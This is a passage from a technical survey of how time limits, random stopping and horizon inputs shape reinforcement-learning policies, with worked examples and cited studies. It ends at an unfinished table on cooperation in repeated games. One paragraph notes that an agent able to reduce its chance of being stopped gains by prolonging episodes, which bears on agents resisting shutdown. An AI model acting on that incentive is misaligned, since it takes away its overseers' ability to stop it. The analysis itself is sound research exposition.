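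A familiar time-remaining value can also occur in an unfamiliar situation. The robot starts a seven-step shift at the depot with seven steps left, but in a ten-step shift its learned policy has always brought it to the customer's door by then. Unless it explored a good deal, it has little data on being at the depot with seven steps left. Training on shifts of seven, eight, nine and ten steps would put it in all four states with seven steps left.

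For longer limits, the designer can cap the remaining time shown to the policy at the largest value used in training. This works if the best action has stopped changing by then, which is the condition the turnpike results describe. The delivery robot's policy settles at four steps, so a cap of ten is harmless. But a car nine slots from its exit should overtake with twelve steps left and stay in the queue with thirteen. Suppose it trained in twelve-step episodes and now has 24 steps. A clock capped at twelve makes it overtake from the ninth slot, with about a one in nine chance of colliding before it moves up, even though staying in the queue for the whole episode would get it out with probability 0.92. A car without a clock that always overtakes gains almost nothing from the extra time, because of the risk of collision.

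If the agent is told the limit only late in the episode, a policy without a clock carries on as before. A time-aware policy needs a placeholder reading, such as the cap, until the notice arrives, and the reading then drops to the true value. From that point the policy can act optimally if it has learned what to do in its current state with so few steps left, but it can't undo earlier choices. If the delivery robot is empty-handed at the depot with two steps left when the notice arrives, its drive back was wasted.

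Late notice also leaves less time to exploit the ending. If the machine from the earlier example is given the time limit at the start, it runs hot at each of the last five steps, and its owner loses 25. With two steps' notice, it runs hot only twice, and the owner loses 10.

When a policy runs without a time limit, no value of the countdown is correct. Holding the countdown at its maximum gives the policy a receding horizon. Letting it run down to zero makes the time-aware Hopper dive at step 300, and holding it at 1 from then on makes an agent repeat its last-step behaviour for as long as it runs. A policy without a time input avoids these problems, but it can still behave badly if its training treated every cut-off as a real ending.

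### Counting the value beyond the cut-off

For open-ended tasks, Pardo and colleagues bootstrap from the last state whenever training cuts an episode short, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. With k steps to go before the cut-off, the value of a state s is

v(s) = expected value of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(s_end) ]

where s_end is the state at the cut-off.

In the grid with two goals, the time-unaware agent trained with the time limit as a real ending learned a value of 12.0 for heading to the 50-point goal from four moves away. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the value is 44.6. If the agent's cell is also next to the 20-point goal, taking that goal is worth 19, so the first agent takes it, while the agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping makes the longer trip to the 50-point goal.

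That longer trip is a mistake if the three-step limit applies, because the agent would incur the penalty for three moves and collect no reward. Partial-episode bootstrapping trains a policy to act as if there were no time limit, so it is the wrong training for a task whose limit is uncertain or likely to be short.

Pardo and colleagues tested partial-episode bootstrapping on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They trained agents in short episodes and evaluated them in episodes of up to a million steps. The paper's introduction gives the training limit for Hopper as 200 steps, but its experiment section gives 300 for both robots. For comparison, they also trained ordinary PPO with the same short limit and with the default limit of 1,000 steps. The agents with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed the ordinary PPO agents trained with the same short limit.

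The published curves show the discounted sum of rewards, so they are weaker evidence about very long runs than the million-step limit suggests. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns a steady reward collects more than 99% of its discounted total in the first 500 steps. The million-step hopping run mentioned earlier is stronger evidence.

The cube-pushing task from the first section scores agents on the number of targets they reach in 1,000 steps, 20 times the training limit. The inner walls stop the cube but let the ball through, so the agent can always push the cube out of a corner. An agent that treats step 50 as the end has little incentive to control where the ball and cube are after the first target. Pardo and colleagues chose an exploration setting that suited both agents, so that setting is unlikely to explain the large advantage of partial-episode bootstrapping.

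Another experiment looked at experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large store could badly hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their tests, which used a grid with a fixed start and goal, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the learning rule treated the time limit as an ending, performance fell quickly as the store grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the size of the store made almost no difference to performance averaged over 30 runs.

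The rewards in the grid suggest why. A cell 50 moves from the goal should be worth −50, but if an episode runs out there, the stored step has a target of −1, as if the goal were one move away. An untrained agent often runs out of time, and a large replay buffer keeps these misleading steps long after the agent has improved. Pardo and colleagues point out more generally that the places where episodes run out change with the agent's behaviour, so old cut-offs become obsolete.

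The method depends on the accuracy of the added estimate. If every short episode starts from the same place, the agent may never see what lies beyond the cut-off, and its estimates there will be poor. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting state.

### Policies that take the horizon as an input

If the time limit will vary in use, the designer can train one policy for many limits by making the horizon an input. This extends universal value functions, which Tom Schaul and colleagues published in 2015. These functions take a description of the task, usually a goal, as an extra input, so a single network can estimate values for many goals rather than just one. Adding the number of steps allowed as another input lets the network cover many deadlines too.

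Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, trained a network of this kind to estimate the probability of reaching a goal g within h steps. If the agent has not yet reached the goal and h is at least 1, the best achievable probability satisfies

C(s, a, g, h) = expected value of [ max over a′ of C(s′, a′, g, h−1) ]

When h is zero, it equals 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The recursion is the same one that gave the values for the queue of cars, with the goal as an extra input.

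One illustration uses a frozen lake, a grid of 7 by 5 cells with two holes. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. With six steps, the minimum needed to reach the goal, the agent takes the direct path between the holes and risks falling in. With 24 steps, it goes around them, making one wrong turn that it corrects when slightly fewer steps remain. Two earlier goal-reaching methods learned only one path each.

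The designer can also use the network's estimates to judge a new limit. A policy produces some action even when the goal is out of reach, but a low value of C is a sign that the limit is too short. The best chance of success never falls when the agent gets more time, so a learned estimate that drops as h rises must be wrong for at least one value of h. However, building this rule into the network made performance worse in the researchers' tests.

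The choice of "within h steps" also matters. On a chessboard, a piece that moves one square horizontally or vertically at each step can go from a dark square to a light one only in an odd number of steps. The chance of arriving in exactly h steps therefore drops to zero at every even h, which makes it much harder for a network to learn than the chance of arriving within h steps.

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent's network takes as input a command to obtain a certain total reward in a certain number of steps, and outputs an action. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) trained the network on past episodes. If an agent collected 40 points over the last 25 steps of an episode, its action at the start of those steps served as an example of how to obey "40 points in 25 steps". When the trained agent is run, the program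 updates the command after each step, subtracting the reward just received from the total and one from the number of steps.

In these examples, the horizon is the exact length of a past run, so an agent told to finish in 50 steps may copy runs that took 50 steps, even if it could finish in ten. During evaluation, the program keeps the commanded horizon at 1 or above. If an episode outlasts its command, the agent keeps acting as though one step remained.

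Chance causes another difficulty, because a past success shows that an action can work but not how often it does. Suppose a car is one slot from its exit with one step left, and overtaking gets it out with probability 0.8 and staying with probability 0.5. If the car chose between these actions at random in past episodes, it overtook in 8 of every 13 successful ones. An agent that copies this mixture gets out with probability 0.68, compared with 0.80 for always overtaking. Further rounds of collecting episodes and copying the successful ones would improve the mixture here, but *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) concerns cases in which the method does not converge.

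Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a trained lunar lander followed its commands, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the return they asked for and the average return obtained. But they varied the commanded return, not the horizon, and their usual evaluation commands stayed close to episodes the agent had already achieved. They also found it very hard to train reliable agents by simply placing the command next to the other inputs. Networks in which the command changed how those inputs were processed worked much better, partly because they could not easily ignore the command. A designer who adds a clock to an ordinary network should check that the clock affects the actions.

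### Limits inside and outside the training range

Training on varied limits exposes the agent to a range of clock readings, and the network only needs to interpolate between them. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, gave a robot's policy the remaining time and a time ratio, and report that a single policy can then vary its behaviour continuously. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the result as a way to change a robot's tempo after training. *Chronos Policy* (2026) randomises timing during training and tests robots under changed timing, for example on picking up objects from a conveyor belt whose speed varies.

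A time input can be useful even at values outside the training data. The robots in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* trained only with images 0.1 seconds apart, but the success rates given earlier include tests with other gaps. However, that input measured the time since the last image, which the method used to update its memory by the right amount. Physical time works the same way at every gap, whereas the best action can change abruptly with the time left.

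*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) says that how well an upside-down agent handles a new command depends on the data, the type of policy and the optimisation. More recent research on longer horizons mostly studies how far away a goal is, with no deadline. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when a policy trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. They concluded that it should choose the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route there. They prove that a policy which chooses actions by a suitable measure of distance has this property in a deterministic world. If that policy is also optimal for all goals within some distance, it is optimal for every goal, which they prove by repeatedly doubling the distance.

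The theorem requires the policy to succeed on nearby goals from everywhere in the environment. It also doesn't hold for policies without the waypoint property, and Myers and colleagues construct policies that are optimal up to a horizon H and suboptimal at H + 1. In experiments, they measured what fraction of the success rate remains when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, the fraction was about 0.8 for their best method. At that rate, a policy that always succeeds at the trained distance would succeed about half the time at eight times the distance. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones, where no method generalised perfectly.

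These results don't transfer directly to time limits. A robot walking to a distant goal can reuse what it learned about nearby goals, because each stretch of the walk is itself a short walk. But the car in the ninth slot needs an action at thirteen steps that was never correct at twelve, and no waypoint indicates the change.

Training on longer horizons can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby goals. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on goals at various distances and then tested them only on nearby subgoals chosen by a perfect planner. Policies that imitated recorded behaviour became much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training included more distant goals. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also became worse, but by less.

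One explanation is that distant goals reveal less about the next action. If a robot has to put three objects in place, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so knowing the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. Policies trained on distant goals became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, even when the goal was nearby. Training these policies to match the sensitivity of short-range ones improved performance across 16 environments.

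Something similar could happen with a clock, although Zhou and colleagues did not test one. In a 1,000-step episode, the best action may depend on the remaining time only in the last ten steps, so the other 990 provide little training signal for using the clock. A designer who samples time limits between 10 and 1,000 could sample short episodes more often, or train more on the last steps of long ones. Naderian and colleagues did something close to this by favouring short horizons early in training.

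If the environment's rules don't change with time, the designer can also avoid extrapolating by training the agent on longer horizons before it has to act on them. An agent that has learned values for horizons up to 12 can learn those for 13 to 24 from its stored transitions, without running longer episodes.

### When deliberation takes time

The clock can also fail to help because taking longer had no consequences in training. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of interaction in which time keeps passing while an agent deliberates. In its simplest experiment, an agent receives one task of random difficulty, with 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds until the deadline. The agent chooses among five modes of deliberation that take 0.2, 0.8, 1.6, 3 or 5 seconds, and slower modes are more likely to succeed. It gains 4 points for success and loses 2 for failing or running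 out of time.

Two agents trained on the same tasks with the same Q-learning method. During training, deliberation used up time for one agent but was instantaneous for the other. Both agents received the urgency and difficulty of each task as inputs, so both were time-aware. The table shows the results when deliberation took time for both.

| Deliberation during training | Success | Timeouts | Use of the slowest mode |
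|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | 16.1% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| Took time | 46.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% |

The 79% follows almost entirely from the design. The slowest mode takes five seconds and fits only the eight-second deadline, so if the five deadlines are equally common, an agent that always chooses this mode runs out of time in 80% of episodes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often real agents would time out, but it shows that an agent can ignore a deadline in its input because the deadline made no difference to its reward in training.

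In a longer version, each episode had ten consecutive tasks, so slow deliberation early on left less time for later tasks. The agent trained with instantaneous deliberation timed out on 88.9% of tasks, compared with 3.7% for the other agent. Li and colleagues evaluated each agent on 3,000 episodes but trained each only once, so their confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

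In the reverse test, the agent trained with time costs was placed in a world where deliberation was instantaneous. In the single-task version it succeeded 46.1% of the time, about the same as before, while the agent trained for that world succeeded 75.6% of the time. The deadlines still appeared in its input, so the agent trained with time costs kept hurrying although it no longer needed to.

Another of their experiments resembles a time limit announced late, which is of little use to an agent that can't act on it until it finishes its current job. A robot on patrol spends 20 steps handling each checkpoint. Alarms go off elsewhere without warning, and the robot has 14 to 22 steps to deal with each one. An agent that could interrupt its work at any step resolved 90.9% of alarms, while one that had to finish its current job before changing plans resolved 51.5%.

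Li and colleagues then trained a language model on mathematics problems with requested budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that such models generate). They rewarded it only for correct answers within the budget. For comparison, they trained two copies, one with a hard cap of 8,000 tokens and the other with 16,000, and rewarded them for correctness alone. At test time, every model could write up to 32,768 tokens.

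When asked for 1,000 tokens, the budget-trained model gave a correct answer within the budget 73.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the copy trained under the 8,000-token cap. The budget-trained model used 421 tokens on average for this request, and 1,409 when asked for 8,000. The copies trained under caps changed their lengths much less between requests, and their caps still affected them after they no longer applied. For the 1,000-token request, the copy trained under the smaller cap averaged 1,892 tokens and the other averaged 5,120.

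### A test with two clocks

In ordinary testing, the time limit shown to the agent and the time at which the episode actually ends change together, so a change in behaviour can't be traced to either one. The designer can separate their effects by changing each independently. Suppose a Hopper trained with a 300-step limit dives at the end of each episode. The table shows when it would dive under four explanations of the dive.

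| True limit | Displayed limit | Follows the display | Counts its own steps | Detects the true end some other way | Ignores time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | Near 300 | Near 300 | Near 300 | No link to the limit |
| 250 | 250 | Near 250 | No dive | Near 250 | No link to the limit |
| 250 | 200 | Near 200 | No dive | Near 250 | No link to the limit |
| 400 | 350 | Near 350 | Near 300 | Near 400 | No link to the limit |

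In the original setting, an agent that reads the clock can't be distinguished from one that counts steps. The 250-step episode with a displayed limit of 200 separates them using only familiar clock readings. The last row puts each of the three possible dives at a different step, but it includes clock readings above 300, and odd behaviour there may come from the new readings, so the designer should run the shorter tests first.

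An agent may also combine several signals, or dive at none of these times. To measure the clock's effect directly, the designer can record the agent's situation at many points, change only the displayed time, and compare the actions the policy chooses. If the agent has a memory, the designer has to change the displayed time from the start of the episode onward, because otherwise the memory will already contain earlier, unaltered readings. The same comparison works for a language model given a false limit.

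Using the same starting states and random seeds in every setting makes small changes in behaviour easier to detect. The designer should also compare what the agent does at each step, because total reward depends on the length of the episode. A Hopper that dives at step 200 of a 250-step episode loses reward for the remaining 50 steps, but the low total wouldn't show whether the agent had followed the false clock or hopped badly.

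## Random and unknown stopping times

A designer can end the episode at a random step that nobody knows in advance, instead of announcing the end late. Whether this removes end-of-episode behaviour depends on how the probability of stopping changes over time.

### A constant chance of stopping

Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, whatever the agent has done. The agent always collects the first reward. It collects the second only if the episode continues once, which has probability γ, and the third only if it continues twice, which has probability γ². If rₕ is the expected reward at step h in an episode that gets that far, the expected total is

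r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This is the discounted sum over an infinite horizon, so some optimal policy is stationary. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) describes the discount factor as a model of a finite, random lifetime. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves the equivalence and traces it to a 1970 book by Derman.

The policy can ignore the time when the chance of stopping is the same at every step. The number of remaining steps then has the same distribution after 500 steps as at the start, so the agent faces the same problem each time it returns to a state.

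If the delivery robot's shift has a 1% chance of ending after each step, it lasts 100 steps on average. The always-repeat policy then earns about 75 points on average, the same as its discounted return at γ = 0.99. But individual shifts vary widely. Half end by step 69 and earn at most 52 points, while one in twenty lasts at least 300 steps and earns more than 220. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only in expectation, so it doesn't help an agent that has to reach, say, 100 points before the shift ends.

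A designer can train for a constant chance of stopping by ending episodes at random and adding up the rewards without discounting, or by letting episodes continue and discounting by γ. Doing both counts the risk twice. If episodes stop with a 1% chance per step and the learning rule also discounts by γ = 0.99, the weight on future rewards falls by about 2% with each step, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50.

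### Jumping when the last step is uncertain

In the Last Moment problem, a jump earns 1 and every step after it gives −1. With a constant chance of stopping, the agent can expect γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ) further steps after the current one, so jumping is worth

1 − γ/(1−γ)

The value of a jump is positive only if γ is below one half. With a 10% chance of stopping, a jump is worth −8 at every step, so the agent never jumps. With a 60% chance, it is worth 1/3, and the agent jumps immediately because waiting risks losing the opportunity. Whatever the chance of stopping, the agent never waits before jumping.

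Randomness alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose the last step is equally likely to be any step from 1 to N. If the episode reaches step N−1, at most two steps are left, so a jump there is worth 0.5 on average. The table compares jumping with waiting, assuming the agent acts optimally after waiting. It also covers an episode that has a 10% chance of stopping after each step and a maximum length.

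| Most steps that can be left | Uniform end: jump | Uniform end: wait | 10% chance with a maximum: jump | 10% chance with a maximum: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.44 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.71 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the best plan is to wait for the last possible step and jump if the episode gets that far, although with a uniform end, jumping one step earlier is equally good. With a uniform end and N = 10, the agent earns only 0.1 on average, compared with 1 if it knows the last step. But it still changes its behaviour near the end, and it has to know the time to do so.

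Software usually needs a maximum episode length, and its effect depends on how often episodes reach it. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, about one episode in seven reaches step 200, but only about one in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. An agent that reaches the maximum has the same incentives there as it would under a fixed time limit. A designer who stops episodes at random therefore has to set the maximum far beyond the average length, and a few episodes will still reach it.

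### Rising and falling hazards

The hazard is the probability that the episode stops at the current step, given that it has lasted until now. It is constant in the first example, but when the stopping time is uniform over N steps, it rises from 1/N at the first step to 1 at the last.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) extends the link with discounting to any distribution of episode lengths that the agent can't affect. If H is the length of the episode, the reward at step h has weight P(H ≥ h), the probability that the episode reaches that step. Backward induction then multiplies the value of the next state by P(H ≥ h+1)/P(H ≥ h), which is 1 minus the hazard at step h. If the hazard is constant, so is this factor, and the weights are those of ordinary discounting. Otherwise the best action can depend on the step number.

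For example, an agent might choose every two steps between 1 point now and 1.5 points at the next step. With a hazard of 10%, the later reward is worth 1.35 points on average, so the agent waits. With a hazard of 50%, it is worth 0.75, so the agent takes the point immediately. The agent therefore becomes less patient if the hazard rises during the episode and more patient if it falls. For any two different hazards, there is a later reward for which the agent waits at one hazard but not the other, so only a constant hazard guarantees that the agent can ignore the time in every task.

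The hazard can fall over time when the agent doesn't know an episode's chance of stopping, even if that chance is constant. Suppose half of all episodes have a 90% chance of stopping at each step and the other half have a 40% chance, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. The overall hazard is 65% at the first step. Most of the episodes that survive have the 40% chance, so the hazard drops to 47% at the second step and 41% at the third. In the Last Moment problem, a jump is worth 0.19 at the first step and −0.30 at the second. The agent therefore jumps at the first step or not at all, so its behaviour depends on time at the start of the episode rather than near the end.

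In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) used uncertainty about the hazard rate to explain why people and animals seem to discount the distant future less steeply than a constant hazard would imply. As Fedus and colleagues recount, averaging over an exponential distribution of hazards gives exactly the hyperbolic curve that their agent approximates. Their agent restarts this curve at every step, so it ignores the evidence about the hazard that its survival so far provides.

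When an episode has one of several constant hazards, the best policy eventually stops changing. In *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, Carmon and Shwartz (2008) prove this for finite problems whose discount function is a suitable sum of exponential ones. In *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, Carmon (2007) explains that the most slowly decaying term determines the late policy. In the example, that term comes from the episodes with a 40% hazard. The theorem doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting, which decays too slowly.

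Carmon and Shwartz also give a case in which the policy never settles. Their discount function is exponential, except that every sixth step has double weight. With a base discount factor of 1/2, it corresponds to a hazard that repeats every six steps: 75% once, 50% four times, then zero. The agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 3, followed by a two-step wait before the next choice, and a reward of 4, followed by a four-step wait. The best policy alternates between the two forever, collecting the 4 whenever the weight is doubled. An agent that people usually switch off at the end of the working day also has a repeating hazard, and might adapt its behaviour to the time of day.

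### Clues to the stopping time

The hazard depends on what the agent observes, so a new clue can make a constant hazard vary. Suppose an episode has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, but a warning light comes on during the last one. Episodes still end at random, but the agent can recognise the last step from the light. In the Last Moment problem, it can now wait for the light and earn 1 in every episode.

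The light has to be very reliable, because jumping at a false alarm loses 9 points on average. If the light comes on in more than about 1.2% of the other steps, the agent does better to ignore it. In this example, a jump brings a small reward and a large later loss. An agent with more to gain at the end, or less to lose afterwards, could benefit from a much weaker clue, such as a low battery or a message from an operator.

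Shwartz argues that an objective that adds up several discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, generally models a process with partial information, although it looks like a model of a process with several timescales. In the example with two kinds of episode, the agent doesn't know which kind it is in. If the designer reveals this, the agent faces a constant hazard in each kind and no longer needs to know the time.

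### Rewards that may never arrive

Random stopping also changes how the agent behaves throughout the episode. Consider a project that costs 1 point per step for 50 steps and pays 60 points on the 51st. In an episode with a fixed limit of 100 steps, an agent that starts the project at the first step gains 10 points. If the episode instead has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, it still lasts 100 steps on average, but the agent has only a 61% chance of reaching the payment. The project's expected value is then −3.2 points, so the agent won't start it.

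The same difficulty arises with the machine that earns 5 points for a hot run and loses 1 point in each of the next ten steps. With a fixed limit, the agent runs it hot in the last five steps. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, a hot run always has expected later losses of 9.5 points within the episode, so the agent never runs the machine hot. If the chance is above about 13%, the expected losses are less than 5 points and the agent runs it hot all the time. Random stopping therefore prevents a burst of damage at the end only if episodes last long enough for the agent to expect most of the losses. A lower chance of stopping makes episodes longer, but the same amount of training then contains fewer of them.

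### Learning with episodes of unknown length

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows how the environment works and how episode lengths are distributed. Mandal and colleagues study an agent that must learn about its environment from a series of episodes. Each episode's length is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the agent's actions, and the agent learns the length only when the episode ends. The average length has to be finite.

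Their algorithm adapts UCB-VI, which uses backward induction and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The adapted version picks an effective horizon beyond which the remaining weights are negligible, then works backwards from there using the hazard at each step. With γ = 0.95, an episode lasts 20 steps on average, but for a run of 100 episodes the formula gives an effective horizon of about 90 steps. A horizon equal to the average length would leave out much of the reward in long episodes.

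Mandal and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. For a constant hazard, S states, A actions and T episodes, they bound it by roughly

√(SAT) / (1−γ)^1.5

so the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Some distributions produce very long episodes more often. If P(H ≥ h) = 1/h², the bound grows as T^(2/3), and halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes. If the agent also has to estimate this distribution from the lengths it has seen, the bound grows as T^(3/4) for large T, and halving the loss takes sixteen times as many. For a constant hazard, having to estimate it adds only logarithmic factors.

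These bounds compare the agent with the best policy that doesn't know when an episode will end. Mandal and colleagues claim that the bounds also hold against a policy chosen for each episode's actual length, but the Last Moment problem is a counterexample. With a 10% chance of stopping, an agent that doesn't know the length earns at most 0, while a policy that knows it earns 1 in every episode. The total gap therefore grows in proportion to T however well the agent learns. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1, as the theory requires, only halves the gap.

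The guarantees also require a great many episodes. Even with only 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.95, the constant-hazard bound requires at least 320 million. The experiments used 100 episodes of a small taxi-driving task, so they test the algorithm well outside the range of the theory. At γ = 0.95, where episodes averaged 20 steps, the algorithm had lower regret than versions of UCB-VI that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30 steps, so assuming the correct average length was not enough to match it. The algorithm also did better in several other settings and matched the best version of UCB-VI in the rest.

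### When the agent's actions affect the stop

An agent often influences when an episode ends, for example by reaching a goal or colliding with something. If the chance of stopping depends only on the current state and action, a stationary policy can still be optimal, because the designer can treat "stopped" as one more state. But the discount factor then varies with the state and action. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, started from seven axioms about rational choice and also arrived at a discount that can depend on the state and action.

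This influence also gives the agent a reason to prolong an episode in which it expects to earn reward. If the delivery robot could cut its chance of stopping from 1% to 0.5% per step, its expected total reward would rise from about 75 to about 150. A constant hazard removes the reason to act differently late in the episode, but not the reason to prolong it. This remaining incentive matters most for agents that could resist being shut down.

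Ribera Borrell and colleagues study policy gradient methods for problems where the agent's policy affects the length of the episode. These methods adjust the policy's weights in the direction that increases the expected return. A program that sums the terms of the gradient along each complete episode can use the same formula as for fixed-length episodes, but one that averages over the states the agent visits must also multiply by the expected episode length.

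A fixed learning rate cannot compensate for leaving out the expected episode length, because that length changes as the agent learns. In a version of MountainCar, episodes shortened from about 10,000 steps to about 100, so leaving out the factor made the effective learning rate rise about a hundredfold during training, and the agent performed significantly worse. In a simulation of molecular dynamics, training with the correct formulas converged roughly twice as fast. Ribera Borrell and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but they used only plain gradient ascent and left building the correction into algorithms such as PPO to future work.

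A designer can also use an artificial chance of stopping to keep an agent within limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calculates a continuation probability α from how badly the agent violates a limit at the current step, then multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. If a violation lowers α to 0.61, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.60, so the agent gives much less weight to later rewards, even though the simulation can continue.

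The method aims to maximise reward while keeping the probability of survival above a chosen level. The paper proves that, for a fixed penalty on falling short of that level, this is the same as adding a constant to the reward at every step. If the agent couldn't affect its chance of being stopped, the constant would add the same amount to every policy's value and leave their ranking unchanged. Here the constant rewards survival, because an agent that avoids violations collects it over more steps.

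In a simulation of a humanoid with 90 muscles, the paper's method produced walking that was, at its best, as realistic as an existing method's. It reached that peak after 21 million steps, while the existing method took 90 million. However, the survival requirement is an average over a random horizon and doesn't guarantee safety at every step. It also doesn't limit total violation. Once the probability of survival is close to zero, further violations barely change it, and the paper constructs a two-state problem in which total violation grows without bound while the survival probability stays the same. For a resource with a fixed budget, such as fuel, the designer therefore needs a limit on the total.

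## Cooperation and defection in a known last round

An agent that knows it has reached the last step of an episode has an incentive to stop cooperating, because nobody can reward or punish it afterwards. If the episode instead has the same chance of stopping after every step, the agent never knows that it has reached the last one. This difference matters most when the agent deals with somebody who can respond to its actions.

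The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows a player's payoffs, using the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 from most of the experiments below.

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects, so a player who wants only points defects in a single round. Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each, while two who always defect earn 10 each.

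### How cooperation unravels

Suppose both players know that round 10 is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. In round 9, both can foresee that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing later and they defect in round 9 too. This is backward induction again, but with two decision makers, and it leads them to defect in round 8 and every round before it.

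The argument assumes that both players know when the game ends, that each cares only about their own points, and that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

In round 10, the last round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't need to predict the partner's move. To defect in round 9, a player must also expect the partner to defect in round 10, and by round 1 this chain of expectations about expectations is nine links long. A small doubt somewhere in that chain could therefore explain cooperation in round 3, but not in round 10.

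### Which premise to give up

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), the economist Reinhard Selten applied the argument to a chain with shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain then decides whether to start a price war that hurts both sides. In the last town a price war would deter nobody, so the chain tolerates the rival, and by backward induction it does the same in all the earlier towns. Selten accepted the logic but found it more convincing to fight the first few rivals and scare off the rest. He gave up the premise about rationality because he doubted that people decide by following such a long chain of reasoning to its end.

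In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson kept the players rational but made them slightly unsure of each other. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With k rounds left, a player could defect throughout, or could cooperate until the partner defects or the last round arrives, and then defect. The second plan earns 2(k−1) points more than the first against tit-for-tat, but 1 point less against a partner who always defects, because the player cooperates in the first of those rounds.

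With k rounds left, the cooperative plan is therefore better on average if p is above 1/(2k−1). This threshold is 1/3 with two rounds left and 1/19, or about 5%, with ten. A selfish partner then also gains by imitating tit-for-tat for a while. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a defection stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. But a selfish player still defects in the last round, because reputation has no value there.

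A player who cares about more than their own points might cooperate even in the last round. Suppose the player counts each of the partner's points as w of their own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if w is at least 2/3. But a player that generous would also cooperate with a defector, because cooperating would then be worth 5w, which is more than the 1 + w from defecting. A player who cooperates only with cooperators must value something else, such as fairness or returning a favour.

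### How likely another round has to be

The remaining reply is that players often don't know when the game will end. If no round is certain to be the last, backward induction has no starting point.

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability γ, and both players use grim trigger. This strategy cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1−γ) points. A player who defects now gets 5 points in this round and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

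3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round. At γ = 1/2, the game lasts one more round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss.

Above this threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who always defect have no reason to change at any γ. If the game has a known maximum length, the original argument applies again, because players who reach the final possible round know that it is the last.

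### People with known and random ends

People cooperate much more than the unravelling argument predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) for a cooperation rate of 10% to 20% in the last round of experiments where players know which round is last. Embrey and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that players came to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and that the first defection slowly moved earlier as players gained experience.

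In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó compared games with a known number of rounds to games that ended at random but lasted the same number of rounds on average. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) report his results and repeat the experiment with six language models. The table shows how often the players cooperated across all rounds.

| Expected rounds | People, fixed end | People, random end | Models, fixed end | Models, random end |
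|---|---|---|---|---|
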